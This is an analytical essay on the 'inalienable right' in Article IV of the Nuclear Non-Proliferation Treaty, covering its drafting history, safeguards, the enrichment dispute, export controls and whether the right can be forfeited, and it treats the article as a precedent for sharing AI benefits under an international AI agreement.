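# The right to peaceful technology: Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for AI

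## What is Article IV, and why does it come up for AI?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Article IV concerns civilian nuclear energy. It contains the phrase "inalienable right", and states have argued since the 1960s over what the phrase covers and whether a state that breaks the rules can lose the right.

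The argument also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers who sketch international AI agreements often propose a similar trade, in which countries accept limits on dangerous uses of the technology and receive some of its benefits in return. Drafters of such an agreement will have to decide what to call those benefits. One option is "right", the word used in Article IV, and countries have more than fifty years of experience with that word in a security treaty.

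### The bargain

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The few countries that never signed include Israel, India and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

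*Text of the Treaty*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the promises of each class in a few short articles. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. It also bars all parties from supplying them with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, for peaceful use unless the material is subject to inspection. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

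These burdens are unequal. Non-nuclear-weapon states accept a flat prohibition and inspections to check that they comply, while nuclear-weapon states are obliged to negotiate. Access to peaceful nuclear technology is part of what non-nuclear-weapon states get in return, and Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, describes Article IV as one side of a bargain. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for thirty years, so he knows the subject from the suppliers' side.

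A party that thinks the bargain has failed can leave. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The state must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it judges them itself. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian politicians were weighing this step in late 2026. According to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian newspaper report on the same debate, several members of parliament argued that Iran should leave because it had never received the benefits the treaty promised, such as access to civilian nuclear technology. Iran had not made a final decision.

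In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. They meet about every five years to review it, and the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. The next is due in 2031. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, written six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026) found the parties still split on peaceful uses, as well as on disarmament and non-proliferation.

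### Inspectors and safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is older than the NPT. Under the treaty, it helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not turn civilian material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and the IAEA says they are meant to deter the spread of weapons by detecting misuse early.

Safeguards work rather like an audit. Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then take their own measurements and compare them with the state's figures. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, this accounting is the basic method, supported mainly by containment and surveillance. Inspectors use seals, for example, to check whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit.

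The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes the work as a yearly cycle of four steps. The agency collects available information about a state and checks it against the state's declarations. It then designs an approach for that state, carries out inspections in the field and analysis at headquarters, and finally draws a conclusion about whether the state is meeting its obligations.

The strength of that conclusion depends on what the inspectors are allowed to see. A comprehensive agreement lets them verify the material a state has declared. To be confident that a state has no secret material, the IAEA also needs an Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives it access to more sites and records. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, gives the IAEA's figures for 2025. Comprehensive agreements were in force in 182 states, 138 of which also had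 an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 138, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material because it had not finished looking for undeclared activity. This lack of proof is not evidence of cheating or a finding of noncompliance, which is a formal decision by an authorised body that a state has broken its obligations.

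The two classes are also unequal in their safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards under voluntary agreements that cover selected facilities, and the IAEA notes that they may withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of those agreements.

### The wording of Article IV

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs says that nothing in the treaty "shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. States hold this right "without discrimination" and must exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid the spread of nuclear weapons. The wording implies that the right already exists and prevents the rest of the treaty from being interpreted as limiting it. The main legal dispute is how far this protects a particular technology or a state under suspicion.

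Under the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and all have the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help further develop peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with regard to the needs of developing areas. The paragraph does not specify what suppliers must sell or how much donors must give.

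Under Article III, states and the IAEA must apply safeguards, such as inspections, in a way that complies with Article IV and avoids hampering a country's economic or technological development.

Most peaceful uses of nuclear technology have little to do with the disputes over Article IV. Nuclear power plants operate in 31 countries, by Goodman's count, while nearly every country uses radiation in other ways, such as treating cancer or preserving food. The IAEA also sterilises male insects with radiation to suppress diseases such as sleeping sickness. Its yearly spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this increase is about 50 per cent larger than growth in prices, population and IAEA membership would explain. Developing countries still complain that suppliers' export controls infringe their rights. Goodman finds little empirical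 support for the complaint, but growth in aid is unlikely to satisfy a government that wanted a particular technology and could not buy it.

### Why enrichment causes the trouble

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, an isotope that cannot sustain a chain reaction, with a small fraction of uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that fraction. Most power reactors run on uranium with a modest share of uranium-235, and a bomb needs a much higher share, but the same kind of plant can produce both. To get from reactor fuel to bomb material, the operator only has to put the product through more rounds of separation.

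Reprocessing poses the same difficulty with plutonium. As a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel, and the plutonium can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon.

Inspectors can establish what a declared plant is making today, but not what its owner will want in five years. A state can therefore build an enrichment plant, open it to the IAEA, follow every rule and still end up much closer to a bomb. The NPT does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and Goodman reads it as generally permitting both when a state does not use them to make weapons. The leading suppliers still restrict sales of the equipment more than the treaty requires. Developing countries reply that the NPT does not distinguish "sensitive" technologies from others.

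These disagreements reached a crisis over Iran. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reported the IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before its conflict with the United States and Israel. At the 2026 review conference, the US representative said that enrichment to such levels had no civilian purpose. Iran maintains that sanctions and attacks on its programme violate its rights under the treaty.

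### Sharing the benefits of AI

With AI, too, a few countries hold a technology that many others want. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) made an early case for international bodies that would widen access. It also notes that poorer communities may lack internet service, computing power or trained people, and that without these they would gain little from AI even if nobody shut them out.

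The usual name for the remedy is AI benefit sharing. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the research organisation GovAI, divide it into three forms according to what changes hands:

- **Resources** are the inputs for building and running AI, such as computing power, data and technical training. Several states might pool computing power, as they pool equipment for particle physics at the European laboratory CERN, or a donor might subsidise cloud computing for developers in low-income countries.
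- **Access to systems** means wider or cheaper use of AI that others have built. Companies could charge less in poorer regions, and governments could finance exports.
- **Money** means a share of the proceeds. A company might pledge to give away profits above a threshold, or a global fund might hold shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

These forms differ in what a supplier can later take back. Chips in a country's own data centre let it develop AI for itself. If the supplier falls out with that country, it can refuse to send more chips but will struggle to recover those it has delivered. It can cut off access to a system that runs on its own servers the same day, and it can stop payments at the next instalment. A recipient is therefore most exposed to pressure when it relies on the benefit that is easiest to suspend, and Clare and colleagues warn that leading AI states may use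 such dependence to influence the countries they supply.

A leading state might share AI resources to support development, or to gain bargaining power, since it could make access conditional on common rules for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing these resources as a possible incentive for countries that don't lead in AI to join a treaty. Drafts and proposals already contain such promises. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes an article on distributing the benefits of safe AI globally, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "equitable and controllable access" to computing power and chips, along with development funds for poorer countries.

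When a state earns a benefit by accepting rules, the obvious sanction for breaking them is to suspend the benefit until the state complies again. It is uncertain how much this would hurt. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available AI models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast, so a country that lost its official share might still have a good deal of AI. The loss would matter most where the market offers no substitute, which probably means the most advanced systems and the chips that leading states already put under export controls.

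### Penalty or wrong

Suppose a country joins an AI agreement, receives subsidised access to advanced systems and then secretly runs a forbidden project. The other parties find out and cut off its access. If the agreement called access an inalienable right, rather than a privilege that the provider may grant or withdraw as it sees fit, the country's government can claim that the cutoff violated its rights. It can also warn other developing countries that they will be denied their right next.

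Their reaction matters because a suspension needs legitimacy. Few governments will be willing to enforce a penalty that most regard as unfair, even if it is lawful. A decision is legitimate here when the people and states it affects believe that a body entitled to make it did so under fair rules. A treaty can remain binding while losing legitimacy. After the 2026 review conference failed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that all the obligations under the NPT remained, while experts cited by Geo News thought the treaty continued with diminished legitimacy.

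Writers on AI governance often describe this as a worry about the "Global South", a loose name for developing countries, which often disagree among themselves. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the NPT, while Bangladesh, a member, is building a nuclear power station. Morocco accepted enough inspection for the IAEA to conclude in 2024, for the first time, that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use. A Vietnamese diplomat chaired the 2026 conference and wrote four drafts trying to find a text that Iran and the United States could both accept. Goodman reports that even on export controls, some countries object but most recognise that the suppliers' guidelines support the treaty's aims.

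Goodman doubts that the language of rights matters much. He calls the debates over it "both bitter and pointless" and thinks that declaring a right has no practical effect. But one episode in his own account seems to count against that view. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that would give up enrichment and reprocessing. Some governments distrusted the offer because they suspected an attempt to deprive them of a right.

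## What does Article IV entitle a state to?

Whether a fuel offer can deprive a state of a right depends on what kind of right Article IV contains. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers use the word "right" for several legal relations, and two of them explain most of the argument here. A liberty is freedom to do something without breaching a duty. A claim-right puts a duty on someone else to provide something or refrain from something.

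If a town has no law against keeping bees, its residents are at liberty to keep them, but no shop has to sell them a hive. A customer who has paid for a hive has a claim-right to it, and the shop breaches its duty if it doesn't deliver. Residents who can't find a hive may feel that their right to keep bees is worthless, but nobody has violated it. Much of the complaint about access to nuclear technology is similar, in that states are free to use the technology but can't find a supplier.

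Article IV contains both kinds of right:

| Provision | Kind of right | Who holds it, and against whom | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: peaceful research, production and use | Liberty | Every party, against every other party | Refusing to help breaches nothing. A party would misapply the treaty if it cited the NPT as a ban on a peaceful activity. |
| Paragraph 2: "fullest possible exchange" | Claim-right to have others facilitate exchange | Every party, against all the others | Blocking peaceful exchange altogether. States dispute whether refusing to sell one technology counts. |
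| Paragraph 2: help in developing peaceful uses | Claim-right to cooperation, with no fixed amount | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states, against parties "in a position to do so" | Giving no help at all, if the state is able to give some. |

Paragraph 1 is a saving clause, a provision that stops a treaty from disturbing rights states already had. Norman Wulf, who led the US delegation to the 2000 review conference, points out in Arms Control Today's *Misinterpreting the NPT* that many multilateral agreements contain one. Goodman agrees that the NPT does not grant the right, and thinks the treaty recognises part of a wider sovereign right to use natural resources.

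According to Goodman, some governments go further and say that other states are obliged to respect their decisions about nuclear fuel. That would be a claim-right against interference, which paragraph 1 does not contain, since it only governs how people may interpret the treaty. If a neighbour burns the beekeeper's hives, the beekeeper can complain under property law. Similarly, a state that suffers an air strike on a nuclear plant may have a strong complaint under the UN Charter or the laws of war, but it is hard to base that complaint on Article IV alone.

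Paragraph 2 is harder to interpret. Wulf contrasts its wording with the flat prohibitions of Articles I and II. He argues that "facilitate" is far weaker than "shall", and that "fullest possible" leaves open what is possible. He was reviewing a book by the law professor Daniel Joyner, who thinks that paragraph 2 binds suppliers and that many of the conditions they attach to sales are unlawful. The wording alone does not settle the disagreement, so both sides turn to the treaty's negotiations.

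### What the negotiators added and left out

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the talks in Geneva and wrote the drafts together. Article IV of their August 1967 draft offered rather little. It gave parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information and a right to contribute to the development of peaceful uses, but it did not mention equipment or materials and obliged nobody to help. Shaker, who had been a member of Egypt's delegation at the talks, describes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) how other governments got more into the final text.

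Mexico proposed turning the right to contribute into a duty, and the two chairmen accepted this in their draft of January 1968. Chile later secured the reference to the needs of developing areas. Nigeria wanted to replace "have the right to participate in" with "undertake to facilitate", because a right to take part in exchange meant little if nobody had to exchange anything. Its delegate said that participation "postulates a dialogue and not a monologue". The Americans at first saw no need for the change and said that any such obligation had to be a general one. The final text has both phrases.

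Italy wanted a firmer commitment because it was short of coal and oil and remembered struggling to get German coal during the Second World War. Reactors were an attractive alternative, but most of the enriched uranium they needed came from the United States. Shaker gives an estimate that the three American plants could do 17.1 million units of enrichment work a year, compared with 400,000 at the British plant. In February 1968 Italy proposed a separate paragraph on the supply of nuclear material and of equipment for using it, with support from India, Pakistan and others. The chairmen did not adopt the paragraph, but they added "equipment" and "materials" to the exchange provision in paragraph 2.

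The UN General Assembly then went a little further in the resolution that commended the treaty to states. According to the resolution's preamble, signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and equipment for processing, using and producing it. This is probably the sentence in the record that best supports a country seeking fuel-making technology, but it is outside the treaty and does not name anyone who must supply the equipment.

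Other proposals failed altogether. The Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested in 1967 that nuclear-weapon states transfer set amounts of nuclear material to the other parties. Delegates praised the idea but never seriously examined it. Mexico suggested adding a right of "access", but the drafters left it out. Goodman reports that several countries also tried and failed to add explicit rights to fuel-making technology and explicit duties to supply fuel.

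Brazil tried twice to secure a right to make its own nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. According to an official history of the negotiations (U.S. Department of State, 2018), US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Brazilians that he could not see how an explosive that moved a mountain would differ from one that removed a city. Brazil's foreign minister had already accused the superpowers of a monopoly that denied developing countries a technology of their own. The treaty kept the ban on countries like Brazil making such explosives, but Article V promised that nuclear-weapon states would share any benefits of peaceful explosions.

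American officials described the duty to facilitate more strongly to the United Nations than to the Senate. The US representative who introduced the final wording at the United Nations called it "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and by others able to contribute. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were in a position to, and that reciprocity might be a factor. Goodman, drawing on the same official history, adds that Washington did not intend the clause to compel anyone to supply material or technology, or to override existing laws, export controls or intellectual property.

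These statements are compatible if paragraph 2 creates what philosophers call an imperfect duty, where whoever owes the duty decides when and how to perform it. A rich man who has a duty to give to charity breaches it if he never gives, but no particular charity can demand his money. Likewise, a supplier that refused all nuclear cooperation would breach paragraph 2. But a supplier that built radiotherapy units for hospitals and refused to sell centrifuges could say it had done its part, and a state that wanted the centrifuges would have trouble proving otherwise.

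In May 1968 the United States gave Australia a diplomatic note listing activities that would not in themselves violate Article II. The list included enriching uranium and stockpiling nuclear material for a peaceful programme, as long as both were under safeguards. It also included fast breeder reactors and research on metallic plutonium. Under the note, however, safeguards alone would not settle whether an activity complied with the treaty, and evidence that its purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would count against it.

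William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, gave the Senate the same explanation. In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton quoted the passage and thought it could hardly be clearer, though he accepted that a paragraph of Senate testimony does not settle a question of international law. The Australian note strengthens the evidence, because the United States gave this assurance to another government that was still deciding whether to join. But the assurance was private at the time, and the United States asked Australia not to press its own interpretations in the General Assembly.

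### Does the right cover making fuel?

Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, has argued for years that Article IV does not entitle a state to make nuclear fuel. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, note that the treaty never mentions such a right, and that some countries asked for access to the "entire fuel cycle" during the negotiations and did not get it. British and Swedish diplomats, among others, warned that making fuel was the very activity the treaty was supposed to prevent. They were promised further discussion of the point, but it never took place.

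New Paradigms Forum, a website on security policy, similarly argues from the treaty's wording that Article IV protects research, production and use of "nuclear energy", which a country can produce with fuel it buys. On this view, Iran has a right to electricity from reactors but not to any particular machine.

The failed amendments give Sokolski and Squassoni's argument less support than it needs. A state that asks for guaranteed access to fuel-making technology is asking for a claim-right. If the other states refuse, it keeps whatever liberty it had before. To remove that liberty, the negotiators would have had to agree on a ban, and they did not, despite the British and Swedish warnings. The treaty's silence about enrichment is therefore weak evidence for a prohibition.

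The export rule in Article III also counts against a ban. It covers equipment designed to process or produce special fissionable material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. This could refer partly to reactors, since they produce plutonium, but it would be odd for a treaty to set conditions for selling processing equipment that the buyer was not allowed to use.

Sokolski makes a better argument in *The Untapped Potential of the NPT* (The New Atlantis, 2010). Article IV protects only peaceful activities, and he argues that an activity should not count as peaceful if inspectors cannot detect a diversion early enough for anyone to stop the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by American experts in 1946, took a similar view of fuel-making, concluding that inspections could never make it safe in national hands. Sokolski also points to hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable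 material that plants in Japan and Britain could not account for, despite IAEA monitoring. Such gaps can come from measurement error, so they do not show that anyone took the material, but inspectors have a serious problem if they cannot tell measurement error from diversion.

This is a strong argument that enrichment is dangerous, but as an account of what the parties agreed, it conflicts with the assurance to Australia and with what governments have believed since. Sokolski (2010) acknowledges this in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. He lists Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Africa, Brazil, Iran and the United States as holding the broad view, and he presents his own reading as a reinterpretation.

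His precedent for reinterpreting the treaty is Article V, which promised states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Nobody supplied one, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives, and the promise lapsed. No country lost anything it valued as a result, but Japan, Germany and Brazil would lose working industries if other parties decided that fuel-making had never been peaceful.

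The US government has since moved towards Sokolski's position. Sokolski and Squassoni acknowledge that officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama had conceded that Iran had a right to enrich uranium. Energy Central, an energy-industry website, reported that the American representative at the 2026 review conference called that right "imaginary". A change in one party's position does not amend the treaty for the others.

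Iran, by contrast, claims a right to the full fuel cycle. Sasan Karimi of the University of Tehran defends this position in Tehran Times' *Enrichment under the NPT, JCPOA, and UNSR2231*, a direct reply to Sokolski and Squassoni. He argues that states keep every sovereign right they have not signed away. Since the NPT does not prohibit enrichment, he reasons, a non-nuclear-weapon state may enrich for peaceful purposes if it complies with IAEA verification. He reads the British and Swedish objections as political concerns that never became law. He cites Joyner for the general principle that the treaty permits whatever it does not expressly forbid. Joyner made a similar case in Arms Control Law's *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right* (2013).

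Karimi's argument shows that Iran has the liberty, but not that anyone has to sell it a centrifuge or leave its trade alone. He moves rather quickly from the absence of a ban to "a broad presumption of access" to technology. The liberty also has limits, which he accepts in principle. A state that enriches uranium to build a bomb is outside Article IV on every reading, and so is one that enriches in secret, if the right depends on safeguards. Whether a state that has broken the rules can temporarily lose the liberty is a separate question.

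Goodman takes a position between these two, that the treaty permits fuel-making but does not guarantee it. Safeguards create a presumption that an activity is peaceful, and a state can forfeit that presumption by diverting material or hiding a plant. This reading fits the record best because it explains why the Americans could reassure Australia about enrichment while rejecting amendments that would have obliged them to supply it. Goodman and Karimi disagree less than the tone of the dispute suggests, since both think a compliant state may enrich uranium.

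Goodman's argument is weakest on paragraph 2 of Article IV. He treats American explanations of "facilitate" as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty and decided together how to answer amendments. Other governments can reply that they signed only the text. A non-nuclear-weapon state with a clean record might reasonably object that a permanent refusal to sell it a whole class of equipment is not the "fullest possible exchange". Shaker, who knew the drafting well, thought that the restrictions the United States introduced in 1978 went against the letter and spirit of the article.

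### What the review conferences agreed

NPT parties have returned to Article IV at their review conferences. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later agreements between the parties can help to interpret a treaty. Joyner thinks the conferences' final documents can do this, but Wulf disagrees and calls them political commitments. He helped to negotiate the 2000 document and recalls that delegates deliberately covered their differences with wording too vague for a legal text.

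Such documents are also scarce. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, only three of the five conferences in that period adopted a substantive final declaration, in 1975, 1985 and 1995. The 1975 declaration reaffirmed the inalienable right and noted with satisfaction that nobody had identified anything in the treaty that affected that right.

The later documents differ slightly on what limits the right. By Sokolski's account, the 2000 document links the right to Article III, which covers safeguards, as well as to Articles I and II. Article IV itself mentions only Articles I and II, so a state could argue that a safeguards violation does not affect its right. Sokolski also reports, with evident regret, that the 2010 document ruled out reading Article IV in a way that would limit the right. Together, the documents support a liberty to use nuclear energy under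 safeguards. They do not require any supplier to provide enrichment technology, and they give little support to the view that enrichment falls outside the treaty.

Another formula comes closer to giving states a claim against interference. In 1978 a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament declared that states should respect each country's choices in peaceful nuclear energy, and the review conferences of 2000 and 2010 used similar words. But the formula also protects existing cooperation agreements and each country's fuel policies, so a supplier can use it to defend its own policy as easily as a buyer can. Goodman thinks that on disputed points, states can reach consensus only on text that repeats the treaty without elaboration. The formula's history suggests that he is nearly right, though states can also agree on new wording if both sides can use it to support their positions.

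### How suppliers behave

Suppliers' own rules have mattered more to buyers than the dispute over "facilitate". In 1971 a group of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, began working out which exports needed safeguards under Article III. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which wrote the stricter guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing. The guidelines also cover dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

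The United States tightened its own law in 1978. According to Shaker, the new act required other countries to renegotiate their nuclear agreements with Washington and restricted exports of sensitive plants and know-how. For a time the United States decided not to export these. Some customers looked elsewhere. European countries were already building enrichment plants of their own and buying enrichment services from the Soviet Union. Brazil arranged to get technology from West Germany, and Pakistan discreetly imported the parts for a plant. So the controls made fuel-making technology harder to get, but some countries could still get it.

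Russia, like Western states, restricts the nuclear technology it shares. Sokolski notes in The Wall Street Journal that Russia has never helped a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT make nuclear fuel. It sells these states its own fuel and offers to take back the plutonium-bearing waste.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which means a buyer has to place all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, not only the item it is importing. Wulf argues that the parties knew about this rule when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and that four decades of such conditions show how they understand paragraph 2. He also notes that 41 of the group's 46 members were non-nuclear-weapon states when he was writing. But practice helps interpret a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree, and the Non-Aligned group, the caucus of mostly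 developing states, has long complained about export controls. The practice shows that suppliers believe they may attach conditions, but it is weaker evidence that buyers accepted those conditions as lawful.

Suppliers have also tried to persuade countries that they don't need their own fuel plants. The 1975 review conference suggested that groups of countries might share regional fuel centres, but Shaker observed a few years later that developing countries had shown little enthusiasm. In 2004 President Bush offered fuel only to countries without fuel plants. He presented the offer as a way to close a "loophole" in the NPT that let states approach a bomb under cover of a civilian programme.

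Sokolski names Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among the countries that would not give up fuel-making in return. The list suggests that distrust of such offers extends beyond the Global South, since Australia and Canada are close American allies. But both also export uranium and may have wanted to keep the option of enriching it for profit. In an essay for the Century Foundation, Sokolski concludes more generally that a state is unlikely to trade its right to make fuel for a guarantee or a subsidy once other countries have conceded that right.

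Later schemes did not ask states to renounce enrichment in return for fuel. For example, the IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member state can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. The reserve removes one practical reason for building an enrichment plant, but it doesn't settle whether Article IV includes a right to enrich.

The United Arab Emirates did make the trade in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and it later built a large nuclear power station with South Korean reactors. The agreement also lets the UAE ask for new terms if Washington gives a neighbour a better deal. The UAE is a clear exception to Sokolski's rule, and its promise shows that a government can agree not to use its liberty even though the treaty calls the right "inalienable".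 Few other states have followed. Turkey, which is building Russian reactors, rejected an American request to renounce fuel-making, according to Energy Central, and Saudi Arabia and South Korea have shown interest in making fuel.

India's case did more damage to the suppliers' position. India is outside the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. According to Sokolski, it also broke its pledges on how it would use American and Canadian civilian aid. The United States nevertheless began negotiating a civilian nuclear agreement with India in 2005, and the NSG exempted India from the full-scope safeguards rule in 2008. Pakistan and Israel asked for similar treatment. Wulf, who otherwise defends the suppliers, calls the American decision "ill-advised" and thinks it put the rule's future in doubt.

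Article IV did not entitle India to anything, because it covers only parties to the treaty, and a supplier does not breach it by trading with a non-party under safeguards. But the exemption for India weakened the treaty's bargain. NPT members had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities to qualify for supply, and India could now qualify while keeping its weapons and the plants that served them. Suppliers that had justified their limits on nuclear trade as a matter of principle now had to explain why they treated a strategic partner differently.

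### Have export controls kept technology from those who want it?

The controls have slowed enrichment and reprocessing to some extent, which is their purpose. It is harder to tell from the evidence whether they have also slowed ordinary uses of nuclear technology, such as power reactors and medicine.

The evidence on aid is encouraging. IAEA assistance has grown roughly sixtyfold since 1968, which Goodman calculates is about 50 per cent more than the world economy grew. Joining the treaty seems to have helped states get aid, since donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries to show that membership brought benefits. The United States and Japan helped launch another fund in 2010. Wulf adds that the United States, the largest contributor to the IAEA's assistance programme, attached no conditions to its contributions. Commercial supply has spread too, with nuclear power in more than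 30 countries today, up from six in 1968.

These totals cannot show that no country was wrongly refused. Aid for radiotherapy may grow every year while a government waits for a licence to import a machine tool and never gets it. Goodman writes that there is little evidence of harm from export controls, but the source he gives is his own earlier article, Goodman (2025), in *Common misconceptions about the NPT*. He may well be right, but a convincing test would need figures on licence applications, refusals and delays, and on purchases that buyers never attempted because they expected a refusal.

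Such a study would also have to separate the effects of export controls from those of poverty. Shaker quotes the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, who observed around 1970 that few states had the industry to turn published nuclear science into a working programme. A country without engineers or a reliable electricity grid would have had few reactors under any export rules.

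## Can the right be suspended when a state breaks the rules?

A non-nuclear-weapon state that keeps the rules may use nuclear energy and, on the reading that best fits the record, may also enrich uranium. The harder case is a state that has broken the rules, for instance by hiding a centrifuge plant from inspectors. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Seyed Abbas Araghchi* (2026), a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Iran's foreign minister called the right "inherent, non-negotiable, and legally binding" and denied that anyone could suspend it arbitrarily. American officials reply that a violator cannot use Article IV as a shield. The dispute often mixes three separate questions: whether a state can give the right away, whether the right comes with conditions, and whether a state can lose it through wrongdoing.

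### Inalienable, unconditional and forfeitable

An inalienable right cannot be given or traded away by its holder. An unconditional right belongs to its holder whatever the circumstances. A forfeitable right is one that its holder can lose, wholly or for a time, by its own wrongdoing.

A right can be inalienable and still be conditional and forfeitable, as voting in Britain shows. A citizen cannot sell her vote, so her right is inalienable. It is conditional because she has to be 18 and on the electoral register. It is also forfeitable, because she generally cannot vote while serving a prison sentence, though she gets her vote back on release.

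The distinction between giving up a right and forfeiting it is much older than the NPT. In 1689 John Locke argued that a man cannot consent to slavery, because he cannot give someone else a power over his life that he does not have himself. In the same passage he allowed that a man could forfeit his life by a crime that deserved death. The Americans who declared liberty an unalienable right in 1776 still imprisoned people for crimes. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in a 1978 essay on euthanasia that a person might be unable to give up the right to life and still be able to forfeit it. Feinberg also distinguished giving up a right from declining to use it, which is what the United Arab Emirates did when it promised not to enrich uranium.

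Writers on Iran often blur these meanings. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, defines an inalienable right as something that nobody can take away or give away. Pandey then quotes the philosopher B. A. Richards, who in 1969 discussed the familiar objection that a man cannot have an inalienable right to life or liberty, since it is sometimes just to deprive him of either. This objection succeeds only against a right that nobody can ever lose. In Locke's sense, a prisoner's right to liberty was inalienable even though he lost it, because he lost it by what he did and not by handing it over.

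Richards also discussed the idea that people have exactly one inalienable right, to the protection of their moral interests, person and estate. A state may keep something similar after a violation. It might have to stop enriching uranium, but the other parties would still owe it a fair hearing and a way to regain the suspended right.

These examples show that a right can be both inalienable and forfeitable. Whether the right in Article IV is forfeitable depends on the treaty, because the examples concern people rather than states, and moral philosophy does not establish what governments agreed to.

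### Which articles does the right depend on?

Article IV protects peaceful uses "in conformity with Articles I and II", so the right is conditional. The clause does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards.

The omission matters when inspectors find hidden activities but no weapon. Suppose a state has secretly enriched a few kilograms of uranium to the level used in power reactors. It has broken its safeguards agreement and therefore Article III, but it has broken Article II only if it was trying to make a bomb, which may be impossible to prove. If the right depends only on Articles I and II, the state can file the missing declarations and insist that its right was never in doubt. If the right also depends on Article III, Article IV did not protect the hidden work, and the state must return to compliance before it can rely on Article IV again.

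When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted a set of principles for non-proliferation and disarmament. One principle refers to exercising the right in conformity with "articles I, II as well as III". Because the parties adopted these principles without a vote, as part of the package that made the extension possible, the wording has a stronger claim to be an agreed interpretation than most conference language.

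Developing countries have used the longer formula too. Robert Zarate, in a chapter of the volume Sokolski edited in 2010, notes that it appears in the final documents of the 2000 review conference and the Non-Aligned Movement's 2006 summit. Many governments at that summit objected strongly to suppliers' export controls but still accepted that the right is tied to safeguards.

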